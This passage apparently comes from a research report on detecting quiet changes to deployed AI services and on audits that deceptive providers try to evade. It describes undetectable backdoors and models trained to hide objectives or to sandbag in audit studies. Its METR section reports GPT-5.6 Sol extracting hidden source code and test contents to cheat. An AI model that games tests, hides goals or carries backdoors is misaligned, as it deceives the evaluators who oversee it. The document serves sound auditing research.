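The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the only clear advantage over algebra questions is a lower price. All three methods struggled with small add-ons like those Anthropic listed among its possible ways to weaken Claude Fable 5.

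From mid-2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Testing at the usual 5 percent level would have produced about 227 false alarms a day (189 × 24 × 0.05) even if no endpoint had changed. They therefore reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. In the table, watching two endpoints for six months counts as one year.

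| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Years of tracking | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
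| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published parameters, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The low counts are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. Even OpenAI's zero is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, and DeepSeek's is compatible with almost any rate.

The method also can't monitor every service or detect every change. It needs log probabilities, which only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. Anthropic's did not, according to a survey by Cai and colleagues in March 2025, so nobody could have used this method to catch that year's faults in Claude. Sending the letter "x" also reveals only changes that affect the reply to "x". Fable 5's hidden limits applied to requests about building language models, so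 an hourly "x" would never have triggered them.

### Prompts on a knife edge

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It searches for border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely reply. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. If two tokens both have a score of 2, each comes up half the time. If a change to the model raises one score to 2.05, that token's probability is 51 percent at T = 1 but more than 99 percent at T = 0.01. At the lower temperature, an ordinary prompt with scores of 2 and 1 would produce the same token before and after the change.

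To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and other numerical noise make near-ties behave like ties. They then record 50 replies to each of five border inputs, and later collect three new replies to each. If each input has two equally likely answers and nothing has changed, all three new replies to an input agree a quarter of the time, and they agree for all five inputs in only about one in 1,000 checks.

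The method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered open models at a cost of $2.20 a year. The MMD test, run at temperature zero, cost $67 to reach 0.88. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78 percent had at least one border input, but the researchers had chosen cheap endpoints. The method also fails where a provider hides the start of the model's reasoning.

A separate trial of 53 endpoints, checked daily for 23 days, found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the log probability study, but the two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the difference doesn't show that changes are becoming more common.

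### After the alarm

One of the eight changes has a confirmed cause. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters on January 29, 2026. Two more changes, at other providers, may match a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. The other five have no known cause.

For the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about suspected changes but learned little. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A new processor, further fine-tuning and an edited system prompt can all shift the same numbers. In one alarm, on a Chutes endpoint, the probabilities had stayed the same, so the cause was probably a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text.

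The researchers argue that any systematic change can affect reproducibility, so providers should disclose all of them. That's a fair standard for scientists who need to repeat an experiment. A clinic that uses the model to explain blood tests also needs to know whether the explanations got worse, which a more sensitive change detector can't measure. Twenty replies of one token each may be enough to show that a model has changed, but showing that its accuracy has fallen by a few points can take hundreds of questions. The clinic also needs the old version's answers to those questions, and it can't collect them after the provider has replaced the model.

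Hardware could partly establish why a service's behavior changed. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can certify which code and parameters they ran. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens per second by less than 3 percent. Providers would have to adopt it, and customers would have to trust the maker of the processor. A certificate would not show whether the new parameters give better answers.

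### Audits by ordinary users

Users notice some problems that no automated probe tests for. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which people discovered or investigated harmful behaviour in systems they used every day. In one, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's preview cropped the colleague out. Other users then tested the cropping software with their own photographs and discussed the results. Twitter had said it tested the software for bias before using it.

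Company testers can miss such faults because they don't know where to look. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that describes images. After launch, users told the team that the software was calling mosques and synagogues "churches". A Persian speaker noticed that Google Translate turned "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. An hourly "x" would have revealed neither fault, because neither system had changed.

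Users are better at finding a problem than at measuring it. Suppose a cropping program picks one of two faces at random, and 1,000 people each try it once with a White and a Black face. About 500 will see the White face in the preview. If most of them post the result and few of the others do, the posts will look like strong evidence of bias. Twitter users did post counter-evidence, which helps, but a reliable estimate has to count every trial, posted or not.

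Formal audits can supply that estimate. Guests on Booking.com noticed that hotels' ratings didn't match the scores they had given, and a researcher who had come across the same problem then studied it systematically. Several other people in the 15 cases were experts, including one who went on to measure the accuracy of commercial face-analysis software. The researchers collected the cases by starting with ones they knew and searching the news and social media for others, so the collection shows what users can discover but not how often they succeed.

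### A feed that changed during an experiment

Researchers can miss a change even when they work with the company that made it. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse chronological feed, while others kept the usual algorithm. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) summarises the results, which appeared in *Science*. People with the chronological feed saw more political and untrustworthy content, so the usual algorithm seemed to protect users from misinformation.

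But Facebook had temporarily changed the algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Meta calls such emergency steps "break glass measures" (Tech Policy Press, *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*). Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a letter to *Science* that the study hadn't taken these measures into account. The letter's abstract (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*) says the measures reduced misinformation in the group that kept the algorithm.

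Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. Suppose untrustworthy posts make up 5 percent of what people see under the ordinary algorithm, 3 percent under the emergency version and 4 percent in a chronological feed. An experiment run during the emergency would correctly find that the chronological feed has more such posts than the algorithmic one, but the same experiment in a normal month would find that it has fewer. The letter doesn't prove that the real result would reverse, but readers can't apply that result to Facebook's ordinary algorithm without knowing how large an effect the emergency measures had.

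Meta told the journal's editor that it had been open about the measures. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had announced the change publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed it widely. An outside record of how the feed behaved from week to week might have alerted the researchers to the change, but each user's feed is different, so there is no single test for all feeds equivalent to sending the letter "x".

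## What mathematics says about testing from outside

Outside monitors can miss a change because they send too few requests or the wrong ones. They can use probability theory to calculate how many requests they need, but the calculation changes if the provider answers auditors differently from customers. Cryptographers have proved that no feasible number of requests is enough to detect one kind of hidden behaviour.

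### Meeting a rare behaviour

Suppose a provider treats a share p of all requests differently, and an auditor sends n requests drawn independently and at random from the same traffic. Each request has a chance of 1 − p of missing the special treatment, so the chance that all n miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, the auditor needs

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

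because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Anthropic first estimated that Claude Fable 5's hidden limits would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. With p = 0.0003, n is just under 10,000. Sending only 3,333 requests, enough for one weakened answer on average, leaves a 37 percent chance of getting none.

Outsiders can rarely sample other users' requests, so they write their own, and choosing the right topic helps far more than sending more requests. If the limits caught half of all requests about training software, a tester who sent five such requests would have a 97 percent chance of having at least one caught.

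An auditor who receives a weakened answer may also not recognise it. With the success rates from the earlier example, 70 percent normally and 50 percent under the limit, about 3,000 of 10,000 random requests would fail even without the limit, and the three weakened answers add 0.6 failures on average. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 46 (one standard deviation), so the auditor can't detect the limit from the number of failures.

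### When a test finds nothing

The same equation gives an upper limit on how common a fault can be after a test that found none. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of n random cases finds no faults, the upper limit on the true fault rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the test would have found at least one fault more than 95 percent of the time. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 1,000 random requests without a fault, the rate could still be 0.3 percent, which is 3,000 faults a day for a service that handles a million requests a day. The limit of about 0.4 changes a year for OpenAI's endpoints came from essentially the same rule, with 3 divided by 6.9 years of tracking.

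*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. At 30 it gives 10 percent, and the exact answer is 9.5.

The result is an upper limit and can be far above the true rate. If a trial had 300 patients and none had the side effect, the limit is 1 percent, even if the true rate is one in 100,000. Drug regulators tell companies to use the rule for some side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

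The rule also applies to each subgroup separately, so a large general test can leave a narrow subject almost untested. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 requests without finding a fault, and 60 of them are about chip design. The limit is 0.1 percent for all requests but 5 percent for those about chip design.

All these limits assume that testers recognise every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. If testers recognise only a share r of faults, the limit rises to 3/(r × n). Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved up to 70 percent of wrong outputs. If evaluators who missed 70 percent of errors checked 1,000 outputs and reported no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3/(0.3 × 1,000), or 1 percent.

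Rare events and unrecognised faults are a problem even when the provider is honest. An honest provider can make the auditor's work much easier by disclosing which requests it treats differently, so the auditor can test those directly, but a deceptive provider can interfere with the audit.

### How two changed answers can hide a gap

Regulators often announce an audit in advance, and providers can often recognise its questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a provider then has to change to pass a fairness test.

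Suppose an auditor sends a bank 400 loan applications, 200 from each of two groups, and allows their approval rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points. The bank's model approves 110 applicants from one group (55 percent) and 98 from the other (49 percent), so the bank should fail. If the bank reports two of the second group's rejections as approvals, that group's rate rises to 50 percent and the bank passes without changing any decisions for its real customers.

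Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so changes in the smaller group have the largest effect. The minimum number of changes is therefore

m = (true gap − allowed gap) × (size of the smaller group), rounded up

which here is 0.01 × 200 = 2. If the smaller group had only 40 applicants, one change would be enough. The bank that raised its cutoff earlier had a gap of 11.25 points, and would need 13 changes to hide the excess in a balanced audit of 400.

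Check queries are one defence. The auditor includes k of them among the 400 applications, after submitting them through the bank's public service, for instance, and treats any mismatch as proof of manipulation. If q is the chance that the bank fails to recognise a check query, the chance of catching it is

P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

With two changed answers, n = 400 and 20 check queries that the bank cannot recognise (q = 1), the chance of catching the bank is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5 percent. This formula treats the checks as independent, and an exact count gives 9.8 percent. For a 95 percent chance of catching two changes, the auditor would need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 applications, which would leave little need for the bank's cooperation. Larger lies are easier to catch, and if the bank changes 13 answers, 20 checks catch it about 48 percent of the time.

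This defence is harder to use with language models because their answers vary. If an honest provider's answer differs from the recorded answer 1 percent of the time, an audit with 20 checks has an 18 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. That is almost twice the chance of catching the bank's two changes. An auditor who tolerates a few mismatches avoids false accusations but makes it easier for a deceptive provider to escape detection.

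### Meta's ad library

Meta used its knowledge of regulators' questions without changing any answers. In 2024, Japanese regulators were worried about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram and searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms, as a simple test of how well the company was dealing with scams. Carrier Management (2025) republished a Reuters investigation, based on internal documents, into how Meta prepared for that test.

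Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to look for scam ads in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Meta had feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity, but Japan did not.

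According to Interaksyon's copy of the report, *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Meta then used the method in other countries, with keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also had its systems recheck every ad that turned up in a new search. A regulator's search could therefore lead Meta to remove the evidence the regulator was looking for.

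Meta replied that this is not misleading, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from its platforms. The deletions removed real scams, and Meta ran a wider campaign against scam ads in Japan at the same time. But the searches could no longer measure how many scam ads were left. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' keywords find 300 of them. Once Meta deletes those 300, the searches find nothing, while 97 percent of the scams are still running. The rule of three can't give an upper limit on how many remain, because the searches were never a random sample of ads.

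CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the European Commission said its own investigation had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements" on the two platforms. That finding was about scam ads in general, so we can't tell from it how much the searches in Japan understated the problem.

### Hiding the audit among other questions

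Godinot and colleagues use the Meta case to argue that a provider shouldn't know which questions the auditor will check. In their protocol, the auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of questions, such as 2,000 loan applications. The provider records its model's answer to every one and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so it can't change them later without being caught. The auditor then picks 400 applications at random and retrieves only those answers.

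A technique called private information retrieval prevents the provider from learning which database entry the auditor looks up. The auditor sends an encrypted request for one entry, the provider's computer combines it with the whole database, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The auditor learns nothing about the other entries. With a database of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval takes about a millisecond.

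The provider now has to change answers without knowing which of them the auditor will see. The gap in a random sample also differs from the gap in the whole candidate set, so a provider that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ by changing

m = (G − L + √(2 ln(4/δ) / s)) × S, rounded up

answers in the candidate set, provided that the resulting target is attainable. G is the true gap in the candidate set, L is the allowed gap, and s and S are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit set and the candidate set. The square root is the safety margin.

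For the bank, G is 6 points, L is 5, s is 200 and S is 1,000. The margin needed to pass with 95 percent probability is √(2 × ln 80 / 200), or 21 points. The bank would have to reduce its gap to 5 − 21 = −16 points, but a gap can't be below zero. At most, it can remove the whole 6-point gap by changing 60 of the 2,000 answers. That is 3 percent of the answers, compared with 0.5 percent in the ordinary audit, so 20 check queries would catch the bank 46 percent of the time instead of 9.5 percent.

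But the theorem proves only that a certain number of changes is enough, not that a provider needs that many. The bank could change only ten answers, which would bring its gap in the candidate set down to exactly 5 points, and pass about half the time. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so check queries would catch it no more often than before. A larger candidate set therefore improves detection only if a cautious provider changes extra answers to be safe.

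An audit of 400 people is also unreliable when the bank is honest. If both groups' approval rates are near 50 percent, a bank with no gap in the candidate set would fail about a quarter of the time by chance. The bank with the 6-point gap would pass about four times in ten without changing anything. Only a larger audit set can reduce this error, and hiding the set has no effect on it.

Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to models trained on three real datasets. In each case, the provider had to hide half of its gap and wanted to pass the hidden audit with 80 percent probability. The table shows three of their seven settings, with 20 check queries.

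| Predictions and groups | True gap | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden audit | Chance of detection, ordinary → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 8.6% → 16.6% |
| Reoffending, by race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 36.5% → 60.1% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 0.6% → 1.1% |

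The chance of detection roughly doubles in every setting because the provider removed its whole gap in the hidden audit but only half of it in the ordinary one. It did this because, judging by the reported sample sizes, the safety margin was larger than the allowed gap in all seven settings. A provider willing to take more risk would change fewer answers, so the doubling depends on how cautious the provider is. Detection is still very unlikely in the hate speech data, where the smaller group is only 8 percent of the total and the gap is tiny.

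Godinot and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the protocol. The regulator must be able to force the provider to take part, and the provider still knows the candidate set, so it could treat everyone in that set fairly and everyone else as before. An auditor could avoid this second problem by having the provider run its model on encrypted questions, but that takes far more computing power and often requires changes to the model.

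### Why the auditor's knowledge has to stay private

Auditors often know the right answers without knowing a model's true answers. For example, they may have a set of past loans and know who repaid. They can then become suspicious if a provider's answers contain more errors than a competent model would make. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) calls this knowledge a prior and defines it as the set of models the auditor would consider plausible.

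An auditor's prior offers no protection if the provider knows it. The proof assumes that at least one plausible model is also fair, since otherwise the auditor could condemn every provider without an audit. A provider that knows the auditor's criteria can find such a model, send the auditor that model's answers, and keep using an unfair model for customers. Public test data is therefore a poor basis for catching a deceptive provider.

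If the auditor's data is private, the provider's best strategy is to make its answers fair with as few changes as possible and hope that the result still looks plausible. How much it can hide depends on how many errors the auditor tolerates. If the auditor accepts errors in up to 20 percent of 400 answers, and the provider's real model makes errors in 15 percent, the provider can add 20 more errors. In a balanced audit, that can hide a gap of 10 percentage points.

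Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested several ways of making the changes, using models that predicted employment from census data or attributes of celebrities from photographs. Providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, often the model's whole gap. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions, the amount a provider could hide fell to almost nothing on the task of recognising whether someone was smiling. On the other tasks shown, providers could still hide something even in the largest audits. Competent models make few mistakes about smiles, so the auditor can set a strict limit on mistakes for that task. On harder tasks, deliberate changes are difficult to tell from honest errors.

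Several auditors can pool their results to get more data, but one of them might be working for the provider. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 honest auditors who each shared only totals, such as how many people from each group got a positive decision. Two dishonest auditors could make a model with a 23-point gap between groups look fair by reporting invented totals.

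Their defence collects the totals in rounds and gives less weight to any auditor whose reports don't fit its own earlier ones. In their tests, clearly unfair models never passed as fair, even when 49 percent of the auditors were dishonest. The method assumes that the provider can't tell the auditors' questions from ordinary traffic, so it doesn't protect against a provider that recognises the audit and changes its answers.

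### Fair-looking explanations for unfair models

Instead of changing answers, a provider can give a misleading account of how the model reached them. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named this practice and showed how to automate it. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Among the people whose decisions they set out to explain, its rate of positive predictions differed by 13 points between men and women. They then had a program search for short lists of if-then rules that minimised

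(1 − β) × (share of decisions where the rules disagree with the model) + β × (gap under the rules) + λ × (number of rules)

A higher β makes the rules look fairer but agree with the model less often, and a higher λ makes them shorter. The best list of rules agreed with the model on 90.8 percent of decisions and had a gap of only 5.8 points. A company could show it to an auditor as a simple summary of its model. The trick was less convincing on data about reoffending, where the rules reduced the gap from 17 to 8 points but agreed with the model on only 74.8 percent of decisions.

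Agreement of 90 percent isn't good evidence that the rules describe the model. Under the formula for changed answers, changing 3.6 percent of decisions is enough to reduce a gap between two equally large groups by 7.2 points. Rules that disagree with the model on 9.2 percent of decisions could therefore understate its gap by that much.

Explanations of single decisions are even easier to cherry-pick. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant "if your income were twice as high, you would have received the loan" and leave out that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough. Both statements can be true, so the applicant can't show that the bank lied.

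In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that their rules fitted new people slightly less well than the people the rules had been built to explain. This suggested that an auditor could expose a misleading explanation by testing it on more people. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations can also work for new people, and even for other models, so they will be hard to detect in practice.

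An auditor with black-box access can ignore the explanation and calculate the gap from the model's decisions. That works unless the provider also changes its answers. Applicants can't do this because they see only their own result.

### Triggers that no feasible test can find

Sometimes the provider is honest but the company that trained its model isn't. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The contractor can then sell this service to applicants.

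Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about such backdoors. One relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can calculate easily but can't feasibly reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. If it holds, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier made by any training method, and no efficient test that relies on queries alone can distinguish the altered model from the original. Someone without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ.

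The other result covers testers with white-box access, who have all the model's weights and the training data. It assumes that no efficient method can solve every case of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Under that assumption, a trainer who uses a method called random Fourier features can add a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

Sending more requests does not solve this problem. Suppose only inputs containing a secret string of 128 random bits trigger the backdoor. By the 3/p rule, an auditor who guesses at random would need about 10^39 requests for a 95 percent chance of finding it. An accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor either, because the altered model gives normal answers to practically every ordinary application.

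The white-box result applies only to random Fourier features, which produce a small network with one hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one other simple kind of network, under a different assumption. They call their result a proof of concept. It doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor in a large language model equally well from people who can inspect its parameters, or that any commercial model contains one.

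A bank can also reduce the danger without finding the backdoor. It could require the contractor to prove that they ran the agreed training method with genuinely random numbers, although this is expensive and works only when the bank specifies the method itself. It could also run the model on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the results. This works if the noise is larger than the changes that trigger the backdoor, but too much noise makes the model's ordinary decisions worse.

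## What an evaluation needs in order to reveal small changes

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no feasible test can detect some hidden changes. But most of the changes described so far were ordinary edits that an auditor could have found with the right method. To compare methods, researchers plant a change in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often auditors miss it.

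### Audits with a planted change

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first such audits in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to hide this goal. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

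Three teams could inspect the model's parameters and search its training data, and all three found the goal. Between them, they used odd answers, traces in the model's internal activity and the training documents. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find the goal.

A result from only four teams is weak evidence that queries aren't enough. If one team was going to fail whatever its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team limited to queries. That team lacked both the parameters and the training data, so we can't tell which mattered. Searching the data worked partly because it contained documents about the hidden goal, which a compiler bug or an edited system prompt wouldn't leave behind.

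In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained one of 14 behaviours into each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train each copy not to confess, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, affected many replies. Others appeared only in particular circumstances. For example, one version gave Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback and treated everyone else normally.

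The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always set the altered model's system prompt and chat with it, and in most audits it had one extra tool. Three of the possible extra tools change the format of the conversation. Text completion gives the altered model raw text to continue, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its reply. In some audits, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for these tools. The agent ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

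| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without a helper, the agent often ignored its tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Some tools also misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Petri's conversations helped the agent find some behaviours but made it less likely to find others. The agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits with the conversations and 17 without them, but it found a hidden concern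 for animal welfare in only 37 with them and 60 without.

Five of the tools required white-box access. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models with the stronger training. The models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate on them was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

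These rates are probably too optimistic for a real service. The agent could assume that something was wrong with every model, and an audit could count as successful even with nine wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than faults that develop gradually in training. However, their models had been trained to hide the behaviour, and the effects of an accidental change would not be deliberately hidden.

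AuditBench contains no unaltered models, so it can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed models trained to underperform on tests with models that weren't. The auditors misclassified most of the models, and some of their errors were false positives. Further training on a correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. The experiment's error rate can't be applied to accidental changes, because it came from few models and a single team of auditors, whose opponents were trying to fool them.

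### Queries or internals

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their conclusions depend on those guesses. With white-box access, they can use gradients, which show how a slight change to an input would affect the output, to calculate an input that causes a failure instead of trying thousands. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show.

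Cen and Alur see advantages in queries that go beyond testing the system as it operates. Auditors can easily repeat these queries, apply the same ones to any kind of model, and use them to look for problems before anyone has been harmed.

The three best tools in AuditBench need no access to the model's parameters, which seems to support studying a model through queries. But they need control over the format around the prompt, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. A customer using the ChatGPT or Claude app would be limited to the methods that succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

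The results also depend on the agent's skill. One planted behaviour was to write programs that pass only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can label, picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent had this clue but asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. An experienced human might have followed up on the clue, so the white-box tools' low scores partly reflect the agent's limited skill.

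Outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, may be the most useful kind of access for detecting small changes to a running service, because it covers details of deployment. An engineer with the deployment records could have seen in minutes that Claude Code's default effort had changed on March 4, 2026, whereas a black-box auditor would have needed hundreds of graded answers just to establish that something had changed.

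Companies resist deeper access mainly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms, binding contracts, and an interface that lets auditors run any calculation on a model without copying its parameters. Google, lobbying on a draft of the European Union's AI Act in 2021, said there would "always be better methods" than access to source code for checking an AI system's performance, and gave an audit of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

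### A model that exploited its tests

Even an auditor with generous access needs tests that measure the right thing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others, it slipped code into its early submissions to expose the contents of hidden tests.

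The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

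This kind of cheating can also hide a small change or look like one. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its score is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 62.5 percent if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. METR believes the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats. If an edited prompt leads the model to cheat on five of the tasks it used to fail, an evaluator who misses the cheating will report a 5-point improvement.

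An evaluator comparing two versions therefore has to read the records of what the models did, apply the same rule to both, and report the cheating rate separately. This is slow work. METR could do some of it only because OpenAI let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before an answer.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than METR's own measurement would have been.

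### Eight requirements and their costs

The failures described so far suggest eight things an evaluation needs to detect and explain small changes, though few evaluators will need all eight.

| Requirement | A failure it would address | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reference version | Customers can't ask a retired model new questions | Keeping old models and software running |
| Paired tests on the live service | Claude's routing error lasted a month | Thousands of graded answers |
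| Ablation of every prompt line | A 25-word limit passed Anthropic's first tests | A separate comparison for each line |
| A dated change log | Most of the shifts found by daily monitoring had no known cause | Giving rivals and attackers useful details |
| Proof of which model is running | Some companies served altered versions of Llama | Special hardware, contracts and code review |
| Queries that nobody can recognise as tests | Meta cleaned up the searches regulators were likely to make | A steady supply of new, realistic questions |
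| Access to internals | The hospital score's training target was the source of its bias | Risk of leaks, and scarce expertise |
| Freedom to publish | A company can hold back an unfavourable report | Protecting real secrets |

An evaluation needs a reference version of the model to compare against. Chen and colleagues could compare GPT-4 in March and June 2023 because OpenAI kept both versions available. A reference also helps auditors with white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting-based methods did.

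The provider has to preserve the harness, system prompt and settings as well as the parameters, because changes can interact. Suppose a coding assistant solves 70 percent of tasks. It would solve 71 percent with a new model and still 70 percent with a new system prompt, but only 64 percent with both. Both changes would pass if tested separately. OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o in April 2025, when each part of an update looked beneficial individually.

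Testing every combination of ten changes would take 2^10, or 1,024, versions. It is more practical to compare the complete new version with the complete old one, and to test the changes separately only if the new version does worse.

An evaluator who compares the live service with the reference every day at the 5 percent level will get about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing that to one a year requires a level of about 0.27 percent, which raises the 1.96 in the formula for paired tests to 3.00. If the two versions disagree on 10 percent of questions, detecting a 3-point fall then takes about 1,640 questions a day, up from 870.

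If each answer costs ten cents and each version answers every question once, that costs about $120,000 a year. A weekly test with the same number of false alarms a year would need about 1,120 questions each time and cost about $12,000 a year, but a fault could go unnoticed for a week.

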